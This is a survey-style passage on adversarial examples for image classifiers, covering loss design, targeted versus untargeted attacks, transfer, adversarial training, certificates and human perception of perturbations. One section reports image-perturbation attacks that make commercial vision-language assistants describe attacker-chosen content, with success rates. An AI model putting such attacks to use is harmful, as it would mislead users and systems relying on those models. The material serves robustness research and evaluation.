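The first part of f is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, which is positive until the target class scores highest. The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to reaching the target class relative to keeping the change to the input small. The constant κ sets how far the target's score must exceed every other class's score before f stops decreasing.

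In the running example with B as the target and κ = 0, the best change for a given c is (−c, c) as long as A leads, which leaves A ahead by 2 − 4c. With c = 0.1, the attack stops at (2.9, 2.1) and A still wins. With c = 0.5, it reaches the boundary at (2.5, 2.5). A larger c has no additional effect because f is already zero. If κ is 1 and c is at least 0.75, the attack continues to (2.25, 2.75), where B leads by 1.

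If the target is C, c must be at least 10/9, and the attack ends at the corner (5/6, 5/6). It doesn't stop at (0.8, 0.9), because B has the highest score among the non-target classes there and f is still positive.

On a neural network, if c is too large, the search moves quickly towards the target but ignores distance. When Carlini and Wagner varied c on MNIST, the attack rarely worked with values below 0.1 and always worked with values above 1, but the larger values produced larger changes. They therefore search for the smallest c that succeeds, using 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they write each pixel as the output of a function that stays within that range. They then round the result to whole brightness levels so the altered image is a valid file.

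With κ = 0, the altered image lies close to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that another slight change may undo the misclassification. Carlini and Wagner use higher values of κ to make attacks that transfer to other networks.

They also compared seven formulas for f. The best changed the image about a third as much as the worst, the cross-entropy loss earlier researchers had favoured. The slope of that loss is tiny near the original image and hundreds of thousands of times steeper near the adversarial example, so no single value of c suits the whole search. Logits change much more evenly. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports a similar result for two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack succeeded on every image when f used logits, but only on 88.6 and 93.4 percent when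 it used probabilities or cross-entropy.

The attack also defeated defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network to reproduce the probabilities of a first. The defence had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 percent, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100 percent of images. This suggests that the defence had blocked the earlier attacks without removing the adversarial examples.

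Carlini and Wagner did not test untargeted attacks, which they describe in a footnote as a faster and often less accurate substitute for attacking every target and keeping the closest result. The untargeted form of f is the margin, with the same floor of −κ. PGD can also use the margin, by increasing its negative, which researchers call the margin loss.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that the margin and cross-entropy losses worked about equally well on most models, though the margin loss was sometimes slightly better. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found the margin loss the most reliable on average, but worse than cross-entropy on some networks. Switching between the losses during a run typically lowered accuracy by about a percentage point more than using either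 alone.

### Class drift

An untargeted attack can fail even if it keeps lowering the probability of the true class. With 1,000 classes, the classifier still predicts the true class at a probability of 0.01 if every other class has a probability of about 0.001.

*Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) addresses what it calls class drift, in which an untargeted attack moves towards one wrong class, then another, and wastes queries on each class it abandons. The method runs an untargeted attack for a few steps, then fixes the leading wrong class as the target. The goal is still untargeted, because the attack stops as soon as the classifier gives any wrong answer.

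The experiments used five ImageNet classifiers and three black-box attacks that rely on the classifier's probabilities. SimBA tries small changes one at a time and keeps those that lower the true class's probability. Square Attack alters random square patches, and Bandits estimates the gradient from its queries. Each attack ran against each classifier on 100 images in three ways: untargeted, with an early target, and with an "oracle" target. The oracle target is the class that the untargeted attack reached in an earlier run, which a real attacker would not know in advance. There were 4,500 runs in all, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

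The early target helped most on the classifier ResNet-50:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | Untargeted | Early target | Oracle target |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| Square Attack with cross-entropy loss | 81% | 94% | 95% |
| Bandits | 25% | 24% | 25% |

Across all five classifiers, SimBA's success rate rose from 67 to 75 percent, a much smaller gain than on ResNet-50 alone. The main test used one random seed, but the gain on ResNet-50 persisted when the researchers repeated the test with five seeds.

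Which class an attack targets matters more than how early it picks the target. With a random target, SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 fell to 14 percent and Square Attack's to 53 percent, both far below the untargeted results. Targeting the class ranked second on the unaltered image from the start worked almost as well as the full method, which begins with a short untargeted phase. SimBA succeeded on 79 percent of images without that phase and 80 percent with it.

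The method gave no benefit when the attack already had a direction. Square Attack normally uses the margin loss, which tracks the strongest wrong class at every step. With that loss and a longer run, it succeeded on 98.7 percent of images with or without the early target. The early target did raise its success rate from 85 to 98 percent with the cross-entropy loss. Bandits did not benefit either, and its success rate fell from 49 to 41 percent on one classifier. Tariolle and Yger attribute this to Bandits' gradient estimates, which already supply a direction.

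There was also no significant gain on two adversarially trained classifiers, whose training data included attacked images. On the one Tariolle and Yger examined closely, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or failed for most images, leaving few for which a better direction could have changed the outcome. They also expect less drift when there are fewer classes, but they tested only ImageNet models.

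### Targeted attacks as a test of untargeted robustness

The margin loss can also send an attack in the wrong direction. Suppose the running example has an L-infinity budget of 1.7, which allows the input to reach B but not C. At (1.4, 0.4), C ranks second behind A, so a PGD run that starts there moves towards C. It stops at (1.3, 0.3), the corner of the allowed square, where the classifier still predicts A. A run from the same starting point aimed at B would succeed. Fewer than 1 percent of random starts fail this way in this example, but the problem can be much worse in other classifiers.

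Gowal and colleagues compare untargeted and targeted attacks in an example with a one-number input and three classes, where the attack can reach only one of the two wrong classes. Following the margin loss leads the wrong way from half of all random starts, so an untargeted attack with two starts succeeds 75 percent of the time. If the two runs instead target each wrong class once, the attack succeeds every time.

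They then tried a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an error was possible, two untargeted runs found it 96.2 percent of the time, but this fell to 92.4 percent when only one wrong class was reachable. Robust classifiers have few reachable wrong classes, so an untargeted test is most likely to miss their errors.

Gowal and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier and a convex budget, one targeted run per wrong class always finds the most damaging input. The difference between two logits is then linear, so the search cannot get stuck at a lower peak. The margin loss is the maximum of several such functions, so it can have several peaks. The proof does not extend to neural networks in general, but many adversarially trained networks are nearly linear around each image.

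The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Gowal and colleagues compared untargeted PGD with PGD that targets every wrong class in turn, giving both the same amount of computation. On a CIFAR-10 network trained by Mądry and colleagues, the untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 44.51 percent and the targeted attack reduced it to 44.05 percent. On another CIFAR-10 network, the figures were 53.70 and 53.07 percent. On an MNIST network, the untargeted attack was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21 percent, compared with 88.43 percent for the targeted attack. That network is less linear around its images, so additional random starts helped more than choosing targets.

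These differences are small, but they can affect which defence looks better. On ImageNet, a network with added noise-removing layers appeared more robust than the standard version under untargeted PGD. When Gowal and colleagues targeted each likely class separately, the two were about equally robust.

Croce and Hein included targeted attacks in AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks for testing defences. It runs:

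- Auto-PGD with the untargeted cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the difference of logits ratio
- a targeted version of FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change
- Square Attack, which Tariolle and Yger were still using in their 2026 experiments

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein tested it on 49 networks without random components. For all but one, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points.

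They also compared targeted and untargeted versions. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD was stronger in 35 of 36 cases, and targeted FAB in 29 of 32. One network's accuracy was 48.4 percent under untargeted Auto-PGD and 35.9 percent under the targeted version. Each image got nine targeted runs but only five untargeted ones, so some of the gain may come from the extra runs. On MNIST, the untargeted versions were usually stronger.

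Using targets also reduces computation. Untargeted FAB needs the gradients of all the logits at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes. The targeted version considers only the true class and one target at a time. AutoAttack limits the targets to the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but leaves 990 untried on ImageNet, so a network may be less robust than the result suggests.

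These tests use targets only to guide the search. Gowal and colleagues and Croce and Hein use losses that compare the target's logit only with the true class's. In the running example, a run aimed at C could therefore end at (0.8, 0.9), where the classifier predicts B, and the tester would correctly count that as an error.

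## How much harder it is to choose the wrong class

Researchers usually describe targeted attacks as harder than untargeted ones. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, explain that an untargeted attack only has to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class, while a targeted attack has to raise its confidence in a chosen wrong class. How much harder this is depends mainly on what the attacker knows. In recent white-box tests, producing a chosen class typically required a change 1.5 to 2 times as large as causing any error. The difference can be far larger when attackers compute the change on one model and use it on another. Such a change may cause an error on more than 90 percent of images but produce the chosen class on fewer than 30 percent.

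### The extra distance in white-box attacks

With full access to the model and a large budget, untargeted and targeted attacks both succeed on nearly every image. Their success rates then differ little, so it is more useful to compare how far each attack must move an image to succeed.

An untargeted attack can go to the nearest wrong class, while a targeted attack has to reach the class the attacker picked. In the running example, the distance is 0.71 to B and 2.46 to C. The distance formula behind DeepFool shows how this depends on the logits. In a linear classifier, if a wrong class's logit is twice as far below the predicted class's logit, that class is about twice as far away, provided the differences between the weight vectors have similar lengths.

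Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the gap on real images, using three datasets:

- VegSeed, with photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed
- Food-30, with photographs of 30 dishes
- ResynthDB, with AI-generated images, which the classifier sorts by which of ten generators made them

They shrank each image to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the subject stays the same while the number of input values rises from 12,288 to 480,000. For each dataset and size, they trained four network designs in four ways, for a total of 192 networks.

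The researchers ran PGD with practically no budget limit and stopped at the first success, to estimate the smallest change that works on each image. They recorded the mean squared error that was enough for the attack to succeed on 90 percent of the images. Mean squared error is the average squared change per input value, or the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values.

The table shows the targeted mean squared error divided by the untargeted one, for the most robust network at each size. The "average" rows use the success rate averaged over all target classes.

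| Dataset | Target | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 | 4.50 | 2.97 | 3.15 |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 | 5.00 | 4.15 | 4.41 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 | 3.41 | 3.71 | 6.48 |

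These ratios compare squared changes, so they are larger than the ratios of distances. For example, a ratio of 2.25 in squared error is 1.5 in distance. Across the table, the average target requires 1.5 to 2 times the distance of an untargeted attack, and the hardest target requires 1.7 to 2.5 times. On VegSeed at 400 pixels, the typical change per value is about 1.7 brightness levels out of 255 for an untargeted attack, 2.5 for the average target and 3.0 for the hardest.

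Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the gap tends to narrow as images get larger, but the evidence is mixed. The ratio for the average target falls at every step only on Food-30, which is also the only dataset where the most robust network has the same design and training at all four sizes. On ResynthDB, the most robust network is a MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an EfficientNet at 256, and a network built on the image encoder CLIP at 400. The rise to 3.90 may therefore reflect the change of network rather than image size. The researchers attribute the rise to very small perturbations, which make the ratios sensitive to numerical error.

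The true gap may also be somewhat smaller than these figures. The researchers tuned PGD's step size to keep the changes small in the untargeted attacks, but used one fixed step size for the targeted attacks. Better tuning might have lowered the targeted figures. The researchers give the ratios only for the most robust networks, and the gap may differ in ordinary ones.

The difficulty also depends on the target class. On VegSeed at 64 pixels, the hardest target requires 6.25 times the squared error of an untargeted attack, compared with 3.82 times for the average target. Morimoto and colleagues note that the required change grows as the classifier's initial confidence in the target class falls. But when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tried every pair of source and target classes, they found none that was infeasible in practice.

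### A theorem about large images

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the relative added difficulty of choosing the wrong class approaches zero as the number of input values grows. Their proof uses concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces.

Consider the cube of all inputs with n values between 0 and 1. If a set fills at least half of the cube, nearly all of the cube lies close to it. The share of the cube that is farther away than an L2 distance of ε is at most

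e^(−πε²)

The limit is about 4 percent for a distance of 1 and less than 0.001 percent for a distance of 2, and it is the same for every n. By comparison, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and two random points in a cube with that many dimensions are typically about 158 apart.

An earlier proof by Shafahi and colleagues applied this to untargeted attacks. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to the true class, the wrong classes together fill more than half, so almost every point is close to an error.

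A single target class may fill much less than half of the cube, so the new proof expands the class's region in two steps. Let V0 be the fraction of the cube's volume that the region fills.

1. Add every point within a distance just above ε0 = √(ln(1/V0)/π). The enlarged region must now fill at least half of the cube. If it did not, the points outside it would fill more than half, and all but a share smaller than V0 of the cube would lie within that distance of them. But the original region has a volume of V0 and lies entirely farther away, which is a contradiction.
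2. Add every point within a further distance ε. By the concentration property, the region now includes all but e^(−πε²) of the cube.

Choosing the class therefore adds a distance of at most about ε0. This extra distance grows very slowly as the target region shrinks. It is 0.86 for a region with a tenth of the volume, 1.48 for a thousandth and 2.10 for a millionth. It does not depend on n, but the L2 distance for a fixed mean squared error grows with the square root of n, so ε0 becomes a smaller part of the total as n increases.

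At realistic sizes it is still a large part. Take 150,528 input values, an untargeted mean squared error of 0.00001 and a target region with a thousandth of the volume. The untargeted distance ε is then 1.23, and the squared error grows by a factor of

(1 + ε0/ε)² = (1 + 1.48/1.23)² ≈ 4.9

The paper's final formula doubles the extra term, which gives 11.7. Even without the doubling, the factor falls to 1.1 only when the input has about 92 million values, roughly the number in a 31-megapixel colour photograph.

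That calculation also assumes that the untargeted mean squared error stays the same as images grow, but in the experiments it fell. On ResynthDB it fell almost as fast as the number of values rose. The largest images had 39 times as many values as the smallest, but the untargeted L2 distance only rose from 0.93 to 1.25. When the error falls like this, the theorem gives no reason to expect the ratio to shrink.

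The theorem also assumes that each class's images are spread out over the cube. It guarantees that an attack succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − U·e^(−πε²) of a class's images, where U is the highest density of those images anywhere in the cube. U would be 1 if the images were spread evenly, but real photographs are crowded into a tiny part of the cube, because almost all combinations of pixel values look like random noise.

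This assumption fails badly in the researchers' own measurements. They fitted a box around the images of each class and estimated its volume. For VegSeed images of 96 by 96 pixels, which have n = 27,648 values, the average volume was about e^(−2.91n), so the density must be at least e^(2.91n) somewhere inside such a box. The guarantee then applies only if the mean squared error is above about 0.93. Turning a completely black image white gives an error of 1. The volumes are rough, since the researchers had to add many altered copies of each photograph to estimate them, but the attacks in their experiments used errors thousands of times smaller than 0.93.

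A further assumption is that no class's region shrinks towards zero volume as n grows. The average region has a volume of 1 divided by the number of classes, but a classifier may divide the cube unevenly. Training uses photographs and doesn't require an even split of the noise that fills most of the cube. If Food-30's 30 regions had equal volumes, the formula would give a factor of 1.4 at 400 pixels, well below the measured 2.63.

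The theorem therefore does not explain the measured gap. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of image size comes from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks.

### Attacks computed on another model

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the change on a substitute (or surrogate) model, then applies it to the model under attack. An untargeted attack only has to push the input out of the true class's region in that second model. A targeted attack also has to move it into the chosen class's region, and the wrong classes may be arranged differently in the two models even if they agree on ordinary photographs.

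A targeted attack that transfers to another model may cause an error there without producing the chosen class. Suppose a second model for the running example has the same logit for A as the first, but B's logit is 2x2 + 0.1 and C's is 4.5 − 2x1 − 2x2. Both models classify the point (3, 2) as A. An attack aimed at C on the first model might stop at (0.8, 0.8), where that model's logits for A, B and C are 1.6, 1.6 and 1.8. The second model's logits there are 1.6, 1.7 and 1.3, so it predicts B, which is wrong but isn't the class the attacker chose. Continuing to (0.6, 0.6) makes both models predict C, but increases the distance from (3, 2) from 2.51 to 2.78.

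Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran untargeted and targeted versions of five attacks on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate network and an L-infinity budget of 16/255, with 10 steps for the untargeted attacks and 300 for the targeted ones. Each cell of the table gives the untargeted success rate, then the targeted one, in percent.

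| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSR | 99.0 / 100.0 | 96.8 / 27.2 | 54.3 / 4.4 | 44.8 / 0.0 |
| DeCoWA | 92.6 / 100.0 | 98.7 / 20.7 | 59.8 / 7.2 | 50.5 / 0.1 |
| L2T | 99.5 / 100.0 | 95.1 / 80.5 | 63.2 / 41.5 | 48.6 / 0.2 |
| OPS | 99.8 / 84.4 | 98.8 / 19.7 | 90.6 / 13.0 | 60.9 / 45.2 |
| STM | 97.5 / 99.9 | 90.2 / 14.9 | 56.7 / 3.4 | 49.0 / 0.0 |

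Four of the five attacks did at least as well on the surrogate when they had to produce a chosen class as when any wrong class counted, though the targeted versions took 30 times as many steps. When the researchers tested the same images on VGG-16, a convolutional network like ResNet-50, the targeted attacks did much worse than the untargeted ones. Targeted success was even lower on ViT, a transformer with a very different design.

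L2T is the exception, with a targeted success rate of 80.5 percent on VGG-16. It was designed for untargeted attacks, but its targeted success rate averaged 56.6 percent across the benchmark's 13 models and defences, higher than any attack designed to target a class. Poor targeted transfer therefore depends partly on the attack, not only on the networks.

The benchmark's untargeted rate counts every wrong answer, including any that the network would have given without an attack. Even the weakest attacks scored about 40 percent against the adversarially trained network in the last column, so it probably misclassified many of the unaltered photographs. The targeted rate of 45.2 percent for OPS in that column is hard to explain, since OPS reached only 19.7 percent on the undefended VGG-16. It also conflicts with the researchers' statement that all the targeted attacks had limited success against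 defences.

Two methods were designed to improve transfer, but neither does well as a targeted attack in the 2026 benchmark. In 2017, Liu and colleagues proposed computing one change against several surrogates at once by averaging their predicted probabilities. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues raised the target class's logit directly and ran the attack for many more steps. In the benchmark, averaging several surrogates fooled four transformers on 32 to 68 percent of images when any error counted, but produced the chosen class on fewer than 1 percent. The logit method produced the chosen class on 22.8 percent of images for VGG-16 and 2.4 percent for ViT.

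Later attacks can target classes that were not in their training data. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) trained a network that produces the change to an image when given one picture of the target class. They trained it on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800, again with a budget of 16/255. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack made ResNet-50 itself predict the chosen class on 63 percent of images, the related ResNet-152 on 57 percent, VGG-19 on 33 percent and ViT on 9 percent.

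They also attacked classifiers trained on different datasets, whose classes the attack's developers had not used. Success rates were 6 to 13 percent on 200 species of bird, where an attack that always produced the same class would average 0.5 percent. Success rates were 9 to 13 percent on CIFAR-10 and 16 to 19 percent on photographs of house numbers. These results are less impressive because both datasets have ten classes, so the same trivial attack would average 10 percent.

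### Models that describe images in words

Vision-language models produce a text answer from an image and a question, so they have no fixed list of classes. A targeted attack on such a model succeeds if the answer describes what the attacker chose, such as a baseball player in place of a monkey. An untargeted attack succeeds if the answer no longer fits the original image. Researchers usually use another language model to check whether the answer matches.

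In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured both rates on three commercial models. They paired 100 photographs with randomly chosen captions and computed the changes on publicly available image encoders.

| Model | Any error, budget 8/255 | Chosen caption, budget 8/255 | Any error, budget 16/255 | Chosen caption, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 20% | 97% | 79% |
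| Gemini 2.0 | 37% | 8% | 89% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 | 25% | 3% | 67% | 26% |

The smaller budget reduced targeted success much more than untargeted success. On GPT-4o, for example, the untargeted rate fell by about a third and the targeted rate by about three quarters. The number of steps may explain part of this, since the smaller-budget attacks had 100 steps and the others had 300.

An attack can disrupt all of a model's answers without controlling what they say. In *VisInject* (2026), an attack on the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B affected every answer, but only 0.41 percent contained the attacker's chosen content. Reporting only one of these rates would have made the attack seem either completely successful or almost completely unsuccessful.

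Targeted success also varies widely between models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports success rates above 45 percent for Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets, but only about 2 percent for Phi-3.5-Vision at every budget. In *Steal the Patch Size* (2026), a baseline attack with a budget of 8/255 made GPT-4o give the target class on 78.5 percent of images. The same attack succeeded on about 13.5 percent of images with Claude 3.7, and a version tuned to Claude 3.7 succeeded on 18.5 percent.

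Results from different papers are hard to compare. M-Attack's targeted success rate on GPT-4o was 47 percent in tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, but 65 percent in *DarkLLM* (2026). *DarkLLM* also reported rates of 34 percent on GPT-5-mini and 42 percent on Gemini 3 Flash.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) report the highest success rates on recent models. They attacked three commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In their best results, the method produced the chosen content on 93 percent of images without querying the attacked model while computing the change, and on 97 percent with a limited number of queries.

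Transfer may be easier here than between ordinary classifiers for two reasons. Wang, Ge and colleagues point out that many vision-language models learn a similar shared representation of images and text, so a change that moves an image towards a meaning in one model may do the same in others. The goal is also less strict, because many different wordings can match the attacker's caption, while a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier has to produce one class out of 1,000.

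### Adversarial training and certificates

The most common defence, adversarial training, adds attacked images to the training data. As Zhang and colleagues formulate it, the developer looks for the weights that minimise the average, over the training images, of

max L(x′, y) over all x′ within the budget

In practice, an attack such as PGD finds an approximate maximum of the loss. The only label in the loss is the true class y, so this trains the classifier against untargeted attacks. It can also protect against targeted attacks, because the classifier cannot predict the target class while the true class has the highest logit.

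Adversarial training can increase the perturbation an attack needs by much more than choosing the wrong class does. For ResNet-50 on Food-30 at 400 pixels, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that adversarial training raised the mean squared error of untargeted attacks 33-fold, or 5.7 times in distance. On the resulting network, reaching the average target class took 1.6 times the distance of an untargeted attack. The gain from adversarial training depends on the network, and for a classifier built on a frozen CLIP image encoder, the squared error rose only 2.2-fold.

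The success of a targeted attack also depends on which distance the developer trained against. Gonçalves and colleagues used an L-infinity budget for their attack. It produced the chosen class on at most 0.56 percent of images against a ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity changes, but reached 13.7 percent against one trained to resist L2 changes.

Developers can apply the same defence to the image encoder of a vision-language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested attacks meant to produce a chosen caption. These succeeded nearly every time on LLaVA with its original encoder. An existing robust encoder gave some protection against small perturbations, but the attacks mostly succeeded again at 8/255. The paper's own adversarially trained encoders suppressed the attacks and still captioned ordinary images well.

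Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, since a stronger attack may succeed where the one used in training failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can produce a specified result on a given input. A certificate against untargeted attacks rules out every wrong class, so it also proves that no targeted attack within that budget can succeed.

The reverse does not hold, because a certificate against one target proves only that an attack cannot produce that class. The attack might still produce another wrong class. In the running example with an L2 budget of 1, a defender could certify the point (3, 2) against C but not against B. That may be enough if only a prediction of C would do harm, as in the cost-sensitive approach of Zhang and Evans.

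## What it means for an altered input to look benign to a person

When researchers write that an altered input looks harmless to people, they may be making any of four claims:

- Invisible: a person cannot tell the altered input from the original.
- Class-preserving: a person can see the change, but the true class is still plain.
- Innocent-looking: a person can see the change but has no reason to suspect an attack, as with a sticker on a road sign.
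- Uninspected: nobody looks at the input before the classifier acts on it.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sort attacks in much the same way in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and look for realistic cases of each. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers only need to follow the fight. The change is obvious but class-preserving. A banned visitor who wants to get past a face recognition camera needs an innocent-looking disguise that guards will take for an ordinary face, but it does not have to preserve anything about the person's real face. A thief who holds a mask up to a stolen phone has no onlookers.

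Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real system where an attack has to be invisible. Attackers may prefer a subtle change, but they usually don't need one. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with stickers or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

### What a small distance guarantees

A small L2 or L-infinity distance is mainly evidence that a change is invisible. If the distance is small enough, people can't see the change, so they still assign the input to the same class. Neither distance measures whether a visible change looks innocent or whether anyone inspects the input.

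Even as measures of visibility, the distances can be too large or too small. For example, if an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. Both distances are then as large as they can be, but the image looks the same. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting most photographs by one pixel also produces a large change by these measures.

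A faint pattern can be easy to see on a smooth sky but hard to see on foliage, even though its L2 and L-infinity sizes are the same. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) mentions textures on a uniform sky as an example of a highly noticeable perturbation.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how often people notice typical adversarial perturbations. They showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each, some unaltered and some attacked with L-infinity budgets of 1/255 to 8/255, and asked whether each image had been altered. People almost always missed the changes at 1/255, but they spotted most of them at 4/255 and more than 80 percent at 8/255. The participants knew what to look for and had seen examples, so casual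 viewers would probably notice less. However, many of the transfer attacks in the previous section used a budget of 16/255, twice the largest tested in this study.

Some papers instead infer invisibility from the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 10 × log10(1/mean squared error) for pixel values between 0 and 1. *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting* treats changes with a ratio above 30 decibels as imperceptible, while *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* requires more than 40. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a ratio of 30.07 decibels, and smaller changes give higher ratios. Every perturbation within a budget of 8/255 therefore passes the 30-decibel threshold, even though Redgrave and Czajka's participants noticed over 80 percent of the changes at that budget.

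A perturbation budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the class a person sees. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on one robust classifier "not infrequently" changed what people saw in a similar way. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people sometimes misclassified images from common attacks even when they had enough time. One participant complained that an attack had blurred part of the object into the background. Benchmarks count such images as classifier errors, although people make the same mistakes.

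### Small biases in what people choose

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested whether perturbations computed on neural networks also affect people who see an image only briefly. They computed targeted changes on ten networks at once, after adding a layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness levels out of 255, which is visible but generally leaves the class plain to anyone with time to look. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

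A perturbation might cause errors just by making the image harder to see. As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but almost never fooled the networks. People made more errors with the upright version than with the flipped one. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate on the upright version. Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. The upright perturbations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the control (95 percent confidence interval).

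Elsayed and colleagues also included images for which both answers were wrong. For example, participants might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Participants chose the target class more often than chance would predict, so the perturbations pushed them towards a particular class as well as causing errors.

With no time limit, the same perturbations generally did not fool people. In one such test, where 50 people classified cats and dogs, Veerabadran and colleagues found a slightly higher error rate with the upright perturbations (13.5 percent) than with the flipped ones (8.9 percent). They acknowledge that large perturbations may hide parts of the image that people need.

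To avoid this problem, they ran three experiments with budgets of only 2 to 16 brightness levels and unlimited viewing time. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In one experiment, one copy might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and participants chose the more cat-like copy in some blocks and the more truck-like copy in others. If they had picked the more distorted copy each time, their answers would not have changed with the question.

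Each experiment had nearly 400 participants. On average, they chose the copy that the networks favoured 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. In the cat-and-truck type of experiment with a budget of 2 levels, participants chose it 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a neural network not used to compute the perturbations.

The perturbation does bias people's choices, but much less than it biases the network's. If it decided the answer on 4 percent of trials and people guessed on the rest, they would choose the target 52 percent of the time. By the same calculation, it decides the network's answer on 71 percent of trials. The task also forces people to answer an odd question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, and someone who picks one does not think it is a cat. When participants classified single images directly,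 they made few errors even at 16 levels. To show that an image fools people, an experiment must let them choose the true class and give them enough time, and they must still choose a wrong class.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess the wrong label that a network gives an image. Most of their experiments used patterns or static that a network had confidently classified as objects such as a bagel or a robin. One experiment used handwritten digits that an attacker had altered, and participants guessed which wrong digit the network had chosen. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance, and these figures were high.

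In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the machine.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Choose the machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
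| Choose among 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight images of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guess the wrong digit the machine saw | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

With 48 labels and 48 images, a participant who chose the machine's label for just two images counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that even blindfolded participants would have scored about 45 percent by this method.

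New experiments also tested harder alternatives. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected by chance, compared with 49.8 percent with random alternatives. People seem to have used colour and shape to rule out unlikely labels. Agreement on a new set of static-like images was no better than chance.

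Most of these images never showed a recognisable object, so they are weak evidence of whether an altered photograph looks benign. The digit experiment is closer to an ordinary evasion attack, and people agreed with the machine on only 16 percent of the digits. They also had to guess the machine's answer after excluding the digit they actually saw, so agreeing with the machine did not mean they had made its mistake.

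### Perturbations that change what people see

Perturbations affect people much more if the attacker computes them on an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed people altered photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. With an L2 budget of 30, about 90 percent of answers no longer matched the original class. Targeted perturbations led people to choose the attacker's target class 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. The untargeted results changed little with viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

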